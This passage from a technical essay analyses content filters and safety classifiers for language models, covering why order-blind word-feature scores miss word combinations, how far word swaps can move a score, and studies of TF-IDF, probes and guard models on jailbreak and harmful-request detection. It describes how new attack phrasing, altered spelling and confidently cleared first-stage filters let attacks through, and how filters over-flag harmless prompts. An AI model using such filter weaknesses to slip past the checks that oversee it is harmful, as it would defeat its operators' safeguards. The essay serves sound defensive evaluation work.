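The cosine divides by |a + b|, which is smaller than |a| + |b| unless the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by |a| + |b| would give an ordinary weighted mean, so when the result is positive, the smaller divisor makes it larger than that mean. Two dissimilar pieces can therefore score higher together than either does alone. Padding can still lower the score by turning the vector away from u. For example, adding (1, −1) to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), and the cosine falls back to 0.71.

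Classifiers on TF-IDF features often have this property too. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, note that TF-IDF vectors are commonly normalised, or divided by their own length. Apart from the constant term, a linear score on a normalised vector is a cosine multiplied by a fixed number. If "picnic" is (1, 0), "thunderstorm" is (0, 1) and both weights are 1, each word alone scores 1 and the two together score 1.41. A threshold of 1.2 then separates the combination from its parts. So whether a linear filter can catch a combination may depend on a preprocessing step that has little to do with the classifier.

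### A non-linear classifier on the average

A more flexible way to catch combinations is to keep the average and replace the linear score. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep averaging network, which passes the average through one or more neural network layers before the final linear step.

Such a network can solve the calendar problem. Let "picnic" be (1, 0), "thunderstorm" (0, 1) and every other word (0, 0). The average (a, b) of an entry then has two positive numbers only if both words occur, so the smaller of the two numbers is a suitable score. One small hidden layer can compute it, because

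min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2

"Picnic thunderstorm Saturday" has the average (1/3, 1/3) and scores 1/3. "Picnic Saturday" has the average (1/2, 0) and scores 0. Real word vectors overlap, so a real filter would need a threshold somewhat above 0. Padding would then matter again, because an entry of n words that mentions each subject once scores only 1/n.

There is a general theorem behind this example. The recipe in *Deep Sets* (2017) is to transform each element of a collection, add up the results and apply a non-linear function ρ to the sum:

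f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

Every function of this form is order-blind. Conversely, every order-blind function can be written in this form when the elements come from a countable collection, as words do. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) restates this result for sets, and Xu and colleagues extend it to collections of limited size in which elements can repeat. For texts, φ can turn each word into a vector with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the bag of words, a list of counts that contains everything about the text except the order, so any order-blind rule is some function ρ of it.

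The theorem requires a sum because no function of the mean alone can determine whether "bites" occurs at least twice. Giving the classifier the text's length as an extra input solves this problem. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a suitable ρ.

### Why an additive score cannot represent an interaction

No choice of word scores would give a linear filter the same ability. Suppose the calendar program should warn about a picnic in snow and skiing in a heatwave, but not about a picnic in a heatwave or skiing in snow. Let p, k, h and s be the scores of "picnic", "skiing", "heatwave" and "snow".

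| Entry | Skiing? | Snow? | Warn? | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic, heatwave | 0 | 0 | 0 | p + h |
| Picnic, snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | p + s |
| Skiing, heatwave | 1 | 0 | 1 | k + h |
| Skiing, snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | k + s |

The "Warn?" column is the exclusive-or of the two columns before it, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the filter to get all four entries right, p + s and k + h must each be above the threshold T, so their sum is more than 2T. But p + h and k + s must each be at most T, so their sum is at most 2T. This is impossible because both sums equal p + k + h + s. Averaging instead of adding halves every score, so it leads to the same contradiction.

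What the sum lacks is an interaction. In the formal definition that *Function Trees* (2024) gives, two variables do not interact if the function can be written as a sum of two functions, each of which leaves out one of the variables. For two yes-or-no variables, *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) describes a simple test. Three of the four possible inputs fix a plane, and the variables interact if the fourth value lies off it. The deviation is

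δ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For any additive score, δ is 0. For exclusive-or, δ is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and for "both words occur", δ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The rule about picnics and thunderstorms contains an exclusive-or as well. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that "and" and "or" both consist of an exclusive-or plus the separate effects of the two variables. If x and y are 1 when their word occurs and 0 otherwise,

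x and y = (x + y − xor(x, y)) / 2

x or y = (x + y + xor(x, y)) / 2

An additive score can represent the x + y part of these rules but not the xor part.

A threshold can hide this limitation. If "picnic" and "thunderstorm" each add 0.4 to a summed score, a threshold of 0.5 flags them only when they appear together. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the concept in statistics, points out more generally that a non-linear change of scale can remove some interactions. But no increasing function of an additive score can produce the exclusive-or. In the table, replacing "picnic" with "skiing" has to raise the score in a heatwave and lower it in snow, whereas in an additive score the replacement changes the total by the same amount, k − p, in any weather.

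The imitation also flags combinations that the rule was not meant to catch. If "barbecue" adds 0.4 too, because of another rule, the filter flags a text that mentions a barbecue and a picnic even when the weather is sunny.

Larger combinations are harder to test for. The definition of interaction in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) implies that three variables can interact only if every pair among them does. But a pair's interaction may be detectable only when the third variable is present. If the calendar should warn only about entries that contain all three of the words "picnic", "thunderstorm" and "hilltop", then δ for the first two is 1 in entries that contain "hilltop" and 0 in all others. An evaluation that tests pairs of words in otherwise empty entries would find no interaction.

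### How far one word can move an average

Replacing one word of a text also has a limited effect on its average. If a word with the vector v becomes a word with the vector v′, and the other n − 1 words stay the same, the change in the average is

z′ − z = (v′ − v) / n

If D is the largest distance between any two word vectors, one replacement moves the average by at most D/n, and k replacements move it by at most kD/n. The same bounds hold for the score if D is replaced by R, the range of the word scores. In the running example the word scores go from 0 to 0.9, so one replacement can change the score of a three-word headline by up to 0.3 and that of a 300-word article by up to 0.003.

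This gives the operator a guarantee for each text. Suppose a 300-word text scores 0.4 against the threshold of 0.35. Sixteen replacements can lower the score by at most 0.048, so no choice of sixteen words gets the text past the filter. The guarantee covers only replacements. Adding a word with the vector v also raises the number of words from n to n + 1, and moves the average z by (v − z) / (n + 1).

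Catellier and colleagues prove similar bounds for other representations. For TF-IDF without normalisation, replacing k of n words moves the vector by at most

4 m v k / n

where m is the count of the text's most frequent word and v is the largest weight for rarity in the vocabulary. With normalisation, their bound grows with √(k/n) instead, provided that k is small enough. A text then has to be four times as long to halve the bound, where twice as long was enough before. For word vectors placed side by side instead of averaged, the bound is D√k, which does not shrink with length at all.

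They tested the normalised version on film reviews, first replacing five random words in longer and longer extracts from a review, then replacing more and more words in a review of fixed length. The largest movements of the vector they saw were in line with the bound. Someone who picks the words deliberately could move the vector further than random replacements do, but the bound holds for those choices too.

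Unlike averaging, placing the word vectors side by side preserves their order. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), swapping them in "dog bites man" moves the side-by-side vector by 2, the most the bound allows for two changed positions, but leaves the average unchanged.

Swapping a few words in a long text changes its average score very little. This limits what someone can achieve against a filter by swapping words, but the score moves just as little when those words are the ones that matter most. In a 300-word review, changing "now" to "not" can reverse the verdict while moving the score by no more than 0.003.

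## What filters built on word features detect

Filters built on word features score well in most published tests. On collections of toxic comments or jailbreaks, a classifier that only counts words and short runs of words often comes within a few points of a fine-tuned transformer. Much of this success comes from how researchers build the tests. The harmful and harmless texts usually differ in subject, vocabulary and phrasing, so a classifier can separate them without information about who does what to whom. When tests remove those differences, word-based filters perform close to chance. Probes and guard models (language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is unsafe) also show weaknesses on these tests, even though they have access to word order.

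### Scores on familiar text

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data. One was a fastText classifier that used bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. Bigrams make the classifier slightly sensitive to word order, because "dog bites" and "bites dog" are different features.

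No labelled documents were available, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some. For the harmless half, it answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. For the harmful half, a version of the model trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, was the best classifier on this set, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. fastText, which takes much less compute, ranked below both. A list of names takes even less compute, but it has no F1 score because it covers only some kinds of harm.

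The two halves of this set contain answers to different exam questions, so they probably differ in vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. That makes the set easier to classify than real pretraining data, where a chemistry lesson and a dangerous document can share most of their terms. The ranking did not hold on real documents. The small model alone reduced the trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of its lead over guessing (25%). This reduction disappeared when the top-ranked classifier served as a second step. Adding the list of names to the small model did not consistently help either, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents with those names.

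Three studies from 2026 give scores for filters that use only word features. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of up to 10,000 words and bigrams. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where probes on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter language model reached about 0.975. On sentiment, it scored about 13 points below the probes. They note that TF-IDF does best when the same distinctive keywords occur in the training and test sets. It performed much worse when they held keywords out of training or matched the vocabulary of the two classes.

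*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier, a fine-tuned transformer with 124 million parameters, that covers five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Górski and colleagues compared it with a logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of words, bigrams and runs of three to five characters, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. On validation data, the macro F1 (the plain mean of the F1 scores for the five categories) was 0.911 for the transformer and 0.868 for the logistic regression. They conclude that the task is largely lexical on familiar data.

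Majhi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, with attacks making up 55% of the prompts. Their two best-known word-based methods were a support vector machine (SVM), which computes a linear score, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Both also used eight simple measures, such as the prompt's length and its share of punctuation. The more computationally demanding classifiers were two transformers, DeBERTa and Gemma, and Mamba, a network that updates an internal state after each token in sequence.

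| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | F1, altered spelling | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words and bigrams | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | $7.68 |
| Gemma | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | $13.54 |

On familiar sources, the most expensive model leads the cheapest by one point. On prompts with altered spelling, the word-based classifiers beat both transformers by more than 20 points. Unusual spelling disrupts how a transformer splits words into tokens, so this result provides no evidence on word order. An operator can repair much of the damage by normalising the text before scoring it. When Górski and colleagues did this for six kinds of alteration, their transformer's average macro F1 rose from 0.405 to 0.473, against 0.496 on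 unaltered text.

### What happens on new sources

For the new-sources column, Majhi and colleagues trained on four of the nine collections and tested on the other five, whose attacks use different phrasing and structure. A TF-IDF classifier gives almost no weight to vocabulary missing from its training data, so it tends to score new kinds of attack as harmless. It passed 72% of the new attacks with scores well below the threshold.

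Mamba's F1 score of 0.981 is much higher than the SVM's, but flagging every prompt would score 0.985, because only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts are harmless. Mamba's precision of 0.987 and recall of 0.975 imply that it flagged about 41 of those 100, compared with about 7 for the SVM. Mamba caught far more attacks, but its false positive rate is too high for a chat service.

Gemma performed much better when it had trained on prompts from the same sources as the test. Its F1 on the same five collections was 0.795 after training on the other four and 0.997 after training on a mixture of all nine. That mixture probably included many of the test prompts themselves, so the second figure is weak evidence of how Gemma would handle a new attack.

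Górski and colleagues tested their classifiers on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts. The training data is mostly statements, whereas these prompts are commands that begin with phrases like "Write how". Macro F1 fell to 0.462 for the word-based model and 0.496 for the transformer. The transformer's lead shrank from 4.3 points on familiar data to 3.4, so it provided little extra protection against the change in style.

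The transformer led by 0.778 to 0.642 on micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories before computing a single score. But 97% of the prompts in the set involve crime, so a program that only flagged every text as crime would score 0.910, higher than both.

Probes can fail in the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the last-token activations of seven language models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data, but only 0% to 43% accurate on malicious prompts from two other collections. They failed even though these activations depend on word order.

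### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

A high score on a test is weak evidence that a model understands the text if another model can pass while ignoring most of the text's meaning. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem in tests of compliance detectors, models that judge whether a described case breaks a written rule. For example, a detector might judge whether a company that kept personal data for 400 days broke a rule requiring deletion within 90 days.

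On four of seven public benchmarks, bag-of-words models that never saw the rule reached an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher, with a maximum of 0.98. Human experts had labelled one of the four, so careful labelling does not prevent models from predicting the labels without the rule. The lowest score was 0.57, on a benchmark where a program checks whether a response follows instructions about its format.

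The cases in one benchmark end with a sentence that states the outcome, such as a fine for violating privacy. Deleting that sentence lowered a probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, so the rest of the description also reveals the answer. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a probe that they had trained to separate positive from negative film reviews. It detected violations with a mean AUROC of 0.914, presumably because people describe violations in more negative language than compliance.

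Their own detector is a probe called the Internal Compliance Score. They average a language model's activations for a few compliant texts and for the same number of violations, then take the difference between the two averages as a direction. Ten labelled pairs per collection are enough for this step. The score of a new text is the dot product of its activation with this direction.

The probe and TF-IDF were both tested on eleven collections about compliance and safety, with each collection left out of training when it was used for testing. Both had a mean AUROC of 0.728, but each method detects something that the other misses. On the main compliance collection, the probe scored 0.783 and TF-IDF only 0.523, while on legal questions TF-IDF scored 0.865 and the probe 0.549.

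### Harmful and harmless requests on one subject

A stricter test keeps the topic the same and changes the request. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall* by having language models write pairs of similarly phrased requests, one for a harmful action and one for legitimate work, and reviewing every pair by hand. For instance, a request to analyse a malicious program after a break-in shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt that program for another break-in.

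Schwarz trained two TF-IDF classifiers on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. One used words and bigrams, and the other used sequences of three to five characters. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad test, where the harmful and harmless requests differ in subject. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, on the 70 pairs in the main test. Probes trained on five language models' activations for the same examples fell less, from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. The activations therefore carry some information about the request that the TF-IDF features did not capture.

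This information was not enough for a usable filter. At the thresholds chosen on the broad data, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for one probe).

The harmful request in a pair got the higher score in 83 to 93% of cases. But the subject of a pair affects both scores, so a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something else, and a filter has to apply one threshold to all subjects. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was 23 to 33%.

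Better training data may solve part of the problem. When Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs in three language models, the probes recovered the distinction. The two requests in a pair use different words for the requested action, so the lack of word order does not obviously explain TF-IDF's poor result. A classifier on word counts could in principle learn from "analyse" and "adapt", but its 200 training examples differed in subject, so training did little to make it rely on those words.

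### Changing the rule

Schwarz's pairs have the same subject but different requests. Sadhu and colleagues went further, keeping the case the same and changing the rule it might break. A detector that compares the case with the rule should be less accurate when the rule is missing.

Retraining the probe without the rule changed its mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.955. Shuffled rules and rules from an unrelated field made no difference either. Deleting the case and keeping the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563, so the test could detect a loss. For TF-IDF, deleting the rule raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.931 because the rule's words had only been adding noise.

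Many guard models never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does, and it correctly located the relevant clause 91 to 95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases, so locating the clause was poor evidence that the model had applied it.

A detector that ignores the rule loses nothing on an ordinary benchmark, where the case usually gives the answer away. To remove this shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues built a crossed test, in which two rules and two cases combine into four examples. Take a museum that keeps visitors' registration cards:

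| Rule | Cards kept for 20 days | Cards kept for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cards for at most 30 days | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Keep cards for at least 30 days | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule |

Each group of four examples pairs two rules with two cases. Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer alone. The four answers form an exclusive-or, which no additive score can represent. The researchers made 200 of these groups across eight areas of regulation and used a numerical comparison to determine every label.

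| Detector | AUROC on the crossed test |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF on the rule, the case or both | 0.500 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two guard models | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 |
| Best probe trained on the crossed examples | 0.670 |
| Language model answering with one token | 0.507 |
| The same model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

TF-IDF scored exactly at chance, as the algebra predicts. More surprisingly, the language model that had to answer immediately also did no better than guessing, even though a transformer is sensitive to word order and can represent interactions between distant parts of a text. A detector can therefore fail to compute the right answer even when its representation could support it.

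The same model did far better when it could write out its reasoning first, getting all four examples right in 74% of the groups, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing. Sadhu and colleagues tried this on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt and more computation than the one-token answer needed. The result proves that the test is solvable, but it doesn't show whether solving it requires step-by-step reasoning or whether a fast detector could learn to do it with better training.

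### The form of a request

Besides subject and tone, a probe might use a prompt's grammatical form as a shortcut. To test whether form alone could trigger a probe, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon, for example, became "How to make a bread". They call the resulting datasets "cleaned".

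A good classifier should pass these cleaned prompts, since nothing harmful remains in them, but the probes flagged most of them. Accuracy fell from 98.6–100% on the original test data to 8–37% on the cleaned prompts, depending on the language model and the collection, which means the false positive rate was 63–92%. *False Sense of Security* is easy to misread on this point because one caption calls the cleaned prompts malicious content on which the probes remain accurate.

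Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose again, to between 83 and 100%. This is good evidence that the probes had learned how malicious prompts in these collections are phrased. Rephrasing may also have corrected odd wording, like "a bread", left by the substitutions, so some of the recovery may come from more natural English.

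Naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how typical each word or short run of words (n-gram) is of the two classes, were 84 to 100% accurate when trained on the original data, and more than 95% accurate for most combinations of collections. This shows that the test was easy for n-grams, but not that the probes relied on the same features, since two classifiers can succeed for different reasons. The experiment with cleaned prompts is stronger evidence that the probes relied on these features.

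The language models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, with accuracies of 96.5 to 100% on four collections. So they could judge these prompts correctly, although probes on their activations did not generalise.

A filter that checks a model's replies can also be misled by their style. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines the weights of a TF-IDF classifier that predicts whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The classifier associated success with instructional wording and wrongly flagged a reply for that reason. Successful jailbreaks did not consistently contain such wording, so relying on it can also cause misses. A filter that does so might flag a bread recipe and miss a harmful reply written as a story.

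### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A filter may flag the question "How do I kill a Python process?" because it contains the word "kill", even though the question is about software. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 safe prompts of this kind and measures how often a filter or chat model rejects them. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40 to 80% of these prompts. The probes had also flagged the cleaned prompts, which contained no alarming words, so form and vocabulary each seem able to cause a false alarm.

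Schwarz's probes, by contrast, flagged few of the XSTest prompts. They used a different network layer, method of combining tokens and rule for choosing the threshold, so the two studies do not show which choice explains the different results. But the probes that did well on XSTest also blocked most of the harmless requests in Schwarz's pairs.

In XSTest, the alarming word usually has an innocent sense that is clear from the surrounding words, whereas in the matched pairs the subject really is dangerous but the person has a legitimate reason to ask about it. An operator can therefore learn little from a low rate of false alarms on XSTest about how a filter will treat security researchers or content moderators.

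Guard models raise false alarms too. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard, which has seven billion parameters, flagged 75% of a set of harmless requests from the OR-Bench benchmark that were written to look harmful.

### What a high score is worth

A filter with a high benchmark score can separate two collections of text and will probably separate similar ones. That may be enough for a filter that sorts pretraining data by subject. But the score is a poor guide to performance on new attacks, as the results of Majhi and colleagues show, and it does not identify what the filter responds to. Before crediting a detector with understanding, an evaluator can run a bag-of-words model on the same test. If that model also scores 0.95, the test cannot distinguish understanding from reliance on word features.

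A filter's precision also depends on the share of relevant texts in the benchmark. The newspaper's filter had a precision of 0.67 when 100 of 1,000 headlines were relevant. If only 10 were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 8 of those and about 44 of the rest, and its precision would be 0.15. Górski and colleagues describe a real case. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen scored an F1 of 0.766 on a Polish set in which 44% of the texts are harmful. In an earlier evaluation on real user traffic, where at most a few percent of the texts were harmful, a small version of the same model had a precision of 11.4%.

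Changes that raise a filter's score on familiar text can lower its score on other text. Górski and colleagues trained three versions of their transformer, which differed in how they weighted rare categories and combined the tokens. The versions' ranking on familiar text was reversed on *Gadzi Język*, although their scores on familiar text ranged only from 0.911 to 0.914.

### Cheap filters as a first stage

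The main argument for word features is that filters built on them need little computation. Majhi and colleagues' SVM takes 3.4 milliseconds per prompt and needs no graphics processor. If most traffic resembles the training data, such a filter can handle most of it and pass the rest to a stronger model. EleutherAI's two-step filter for pretraining data works this way.

Majhi and colleagues built a three-stage chain for chat prompts. It searches for fixed patterns, then applies LightGBM, and then uses Mamba for prompts that LightGBM scores close to its threshold. On familiar sources, only 1.9% of the prompts reached Mamba. The chain had an F1 of 0.911, lower than the 0.968 of LightGBM alone. The pattern search probably caused the drop, because the chain scored about the same without Mamba.

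On new sources, the chain had an F1 of 0.573, compared with 0.981 for Mamba alone. The chain sent 20% of the prompts to Mamba, but LightGBM had confidently passed most of the missed attacks, so they never reached Mamba. Tripling the width of the band of scores treated as uncertain raised the chain's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and added about 3.5 milliseconds per prompt. A wider band cannot help with attacks that score far below the threshold.

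A lightweight first stage is therefore safest when it selects texts for closer inspection, with a low threshold. If it also clears texts, every attack with unfamiliar vocabulary may get through, however good the later stages are. An operator can measure how many attacks it misses by sending a random sample of the cleared texts to the stronger model. This takes little compute and would reveal a new kind of attack that the first stage passes with high confidence.

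## Features that add word order to an average

Several methods add some word order to an averaged vector, or to word counts, with little extra computation, and they still take far less than a transformer. Word and character n-grams are the oldest of these methods and the only ones covered here that have been tested on safety data. Discrete cosine transforms and path signatures capture order across a whole sentence, but their published tests use only ordinary text.

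A filter has to add word order when it combines the word vectors, even if the vectors themselves were learned using word order. In *WOVe*, Ibrahim, Gauch and colleagues (2021) changed GloVe, a common method that learns word vectors from counts of nearby words. They counted the nearby words separately for each position, such as one word before or two words after, learned a vector from each set of counts and joined these into one longer vector for each word. The new vectors solved 36% more analogies than GloVe's on average, but they were two to ten times as long, and versions of the same length as GloVe's did worse. Each word still has only one vector, so the average is the same whatever order the words are in.

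### Word n-grams

The headlines "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" contain the same words but have no bigrams in common. The first contains "dog bites" and "bites man", and the second contains "man bites" and "bites dog".

fastText can give each bigram a vector of its own and average it together with the word vectors. Each bigram then has a fixed score, just as each word does. Keep the word scores of 0.2 for "dog", 0.9 for "bites" and 0.1 for "man", and suppose that "bites man" scores 0.8, "bites dog" −0.7 and every other bigram 0. Each headline now has five features:

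- "Dog bites man": (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.40
- "Man bites dog": (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.7) / 5 = 0.10

With a threshold of 0.35, the filter classifies both headlines correctly. Bigrams also let a linear score capture a limited kind of interaction between words, because a bigram counts only when its two words are adjacent. The score for "not great" can therefore differ from what "not" and "great" contribute separately. But the filter has to learn "bites postman" and "bites cyclist" as separate features, and putting a few words between "dog" and "bites" removes the bigram "dog bites".

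Reordering a flagged text can now lower its score, which was impossible with the order-blind score. For example, "man dog bites" scores 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. An operator could also score the single words separately and flag a text if either score is too high, but then the filter would flag "man bites dog" again.

Adding bigrams also removes the guarantee that when a whole text is flagged, at least one of its pieces will be too. Cutting the headline after "bites" removes the bigram "bites man". "Dog bites" then scores 1.1 / 3 = 0.37 and "man" scores 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.38 the filter would flag the whole headline but neither piece. A system that splits long texts itself can keep every bigram by overlapping neighbouring pieces by one word.

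The main drawback of n-grams is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion possible bigrams. Joulin and colleagues keep the table of vectors small by hashing. A fixed formula assigns each bigram to one of 10 million bins, and all bigrams in a bin share a vector. About 250 possible bigrams fall into each bin, but most of them never occur in real text, which makes collisions less of a problem. For longer n-grams they use 100 million bins. The vector for the whole text still has only ten numbers.

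Adding bigrams raised fastText's accuracy on all eight classification datasets tested, by 0.3 to 4.4 points. The gain was smallest for sorting Yahoo questions by topic, a task on which shuffling the training text had made no difference to the LSTM of Shen and colleagues. In classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, bigrams raised accuracy from 93.8% to 95.7%, which removed almost a third of the errors. This 1.9-point gain is slightly larger than the 1.6 points the LSTM lost to shuffling on the same task, so most of the useful word order in these reviews may be local. Training remained fast, with one pass over the Yelp reviews taking 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a 9-layer convolutional network needed 28 minutes on a graphics processor.

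### What bigram counts cannot separate

Two different texts can still have identical bigram counts. Take "wash then cook then eat then rest" and "wash then eat then cook then rest". Both contain "wash then", "then cook", "cook then", "then eat", "eat then" and "then rest", once each. Kontorovich and Trachtenberg (2012), in *Efficiently decoding strings from their shingles*, give the general pattern. If x is a repeated word and the v's are stretches of text, these two sequences have the same bigrams:

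v₁ x v₂ x v₃ x

v₁ x v₃ x v₂ x

The stretches can also change places if each one lies between the same two words. The newspaper filter would then have trouble with this pair:

- A dog that was hungry bit a man that was asleep.
- A man that was hungry bit a dog that was asleep.

"Dog" and "man" both stand between "a" and "that", so swapping them leaves every bigram count unchanged. A classifier that uses only bigram counts therefore cannot tell these two sentences apart, however much training data it has.

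Kontorovich and Trachtenberg also report that Ukkonen conjectured, and Pevzner proved, that exchanges like these, together with rotations of texts that begin and end with the same word, account for every case in which two texts have the same bigrams. For longer n-grams, the repeated pieces around the exchanged stretches must be longer. Trigrams require pieces of two words, so they distinguish the sentence about the hungry dog from the one about the hungry man. Only the first contains "bit a man".

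Bigram counts retain most of the order in short texts. *Document Recovery from Bag-of-Word Indices*, an undated study of privacy, tried to rebuild documents from their counts using web statistics on common runs of up to five words. It scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with the original in runs of up to four words and is 1 for a perfect match. For single sentences from five kinds of documents, the average BLEU was 0.81 to 0.93 from bigram counts and 0.37 to 0.58 from word counts. For passages of up to 20 sentences, it was 0.44 to 0.67 from bigram counts and 0.12 to 0.28 from word counts. Scores fall partly because longer texts repeat more words, so more stretches can swap places without changing the counts, and partly because the best ordering is harder to find.

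### Character n-grams

A filter with only word features treats a misspelled word as a new word. Features based on runs of characters are less affected by misspellings. "Thunderstorm" contains nine runs of four letters, from "thun" to "torm", and six of them also appear in both "thunderstrom" and "thunder storm". A classifier that has learned to associate those runs with bad weather will still find most of them in either version.

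Runs of characters that cross a space also record a little word order. The last two words of "dog bites man" are joined by the run "s m", while those of "man bites dog" are joined by "s d". As with word bigrams, different texts can contain the same short runs. *Unique decodability of bigram counts by finite automata* (2011) gives the example of "katana" and "kanata", which contain exactly the same pairs of letters.

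Spam filters used character features long before language models needed content filters. *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering* (Pampapathi, Mirkin and Levene, 2005) builds one tree from spam and another from legitimate mail. Each tree stores how often every run of up to eight characters occurs in its training messages. To score a new message, the filter starts at each character in turn and follows the tree for as long as the characters match. In the simplest version, every matching character adds one point. Against a tree built from the single word "feet", the word "meet" scores 0 from "m", 3 from "eet", 2 from "et" and 1 from "t", a total of 6. Against a tree built from "meet", it would score 10. The filter divides the message's score on the legitimate tree by its score on the spam tree, and flags the message if the ratio is too low.

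The hardest spam consisted of messages from 2004 that had already passed a widely used filter, almost all of them disguised in some way. The legitimate mail was posts from a linguistics mailing list. A naive Bayes classifier on single words missed 12 to 30% of this spam, and the suffix tree missed 0 to 1%. Much of the difference came from the threshold. With each method at its best threshold, naive Bayes missed only 1 to 2% of the spam but flagged up to 5.5% of the legitimate posts, while the suffix tree made no errors. Linguistics posts are also easy to tell from advertising. On a harder collection, in which some legitimate mail resembled spam, the suffix tree's two error rates totaled 4 to 7% even at its best threshold.

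The experiments measured how well the filter tolerates disguised text, not whether it can tell who did what to whom. The trees used 259 to 765 megabytes of memory and took 0.2 to 2.5 seconds to classify a message, while naive Bayes used about 40 megabytes and took about a hundredth of a second. Pampapathi and colleagues had not optimised their program, so the figures for the trees are closer to a worst case. Current filters usually store a limited set of short runs instead, like the runs of three to five characters in the Polish baseline of Górski and colleagues.

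### Discrete cosine transform embeddings

N-grams record which words are neighbours. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, records roughly where in the sentence the words stand. Engineers have long used it to compress images. Almarwani, Aldarmaki and Diab (2019), in *Efficient Sentence Embedding using Discrete Cosine Transform*, apply it to the sequence of word vectors v₀, v₁, …, v_N−1. The first coefficient is

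c[0] = √(1/N) (v₀ + v₁ + … + v_N−1)

This is the average multiplied by √N, so it is order-blind. Each later coefficient weights the words by their position n:

c[k] = √(2/N) × the sum over n of vₙ cos(π(n + ½)k / N)

For a sentence of three words and k = 1, the three cosines are 0.866, 0 and −0.866. The second coefficient is therefore

c[1] = √(2/3) × 0.866 × (first word − third word) = 0.71 × (first word − third word)

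If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), c[1] is (0.71, −0.71) for "dog bites man" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "man bites dog". Reversing a sentence of any length flips the sign of the odd-numbered coefficients (c[1], c[3] and so on) and leaves the even-numbered ones unchanged.

All N coefficients determine the sequence of word vectors exactly. Almarwani and colleagues keep only the first K and place them side by side, so a sentence needs K times as many numbers as a word. With 300 numbers per word and seven coefficients, a sentence needs 2,100 numbers. Computing them takes about as much computation as K weighted averages.

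Each coefficient is still a weighted sum of the word vectors, so a linear score on the coefficients depends on word order but can't capture interactions between words. A filter needs a non-linear classifier to score "not great" differently from the sum of its two words' scores.

Position is also an imperfect guide to meaning. Almarwani and colleagues found that the c[1] of "man bitten by dog" was closer to that of "man bites dog", which has its nouns in the same order, than to that of "dog bites man", which reports the same event.

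To measure how much word order a representation retains, they used two tasks from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). In one, a classifier has to detect a swap of two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?" In the other, it has to detect a swap of a sentence's two clauses. The table gives accuracies from both studies, and guessing gives 50%.

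| Representation | Swapped neighbours | Exchanged clauses |
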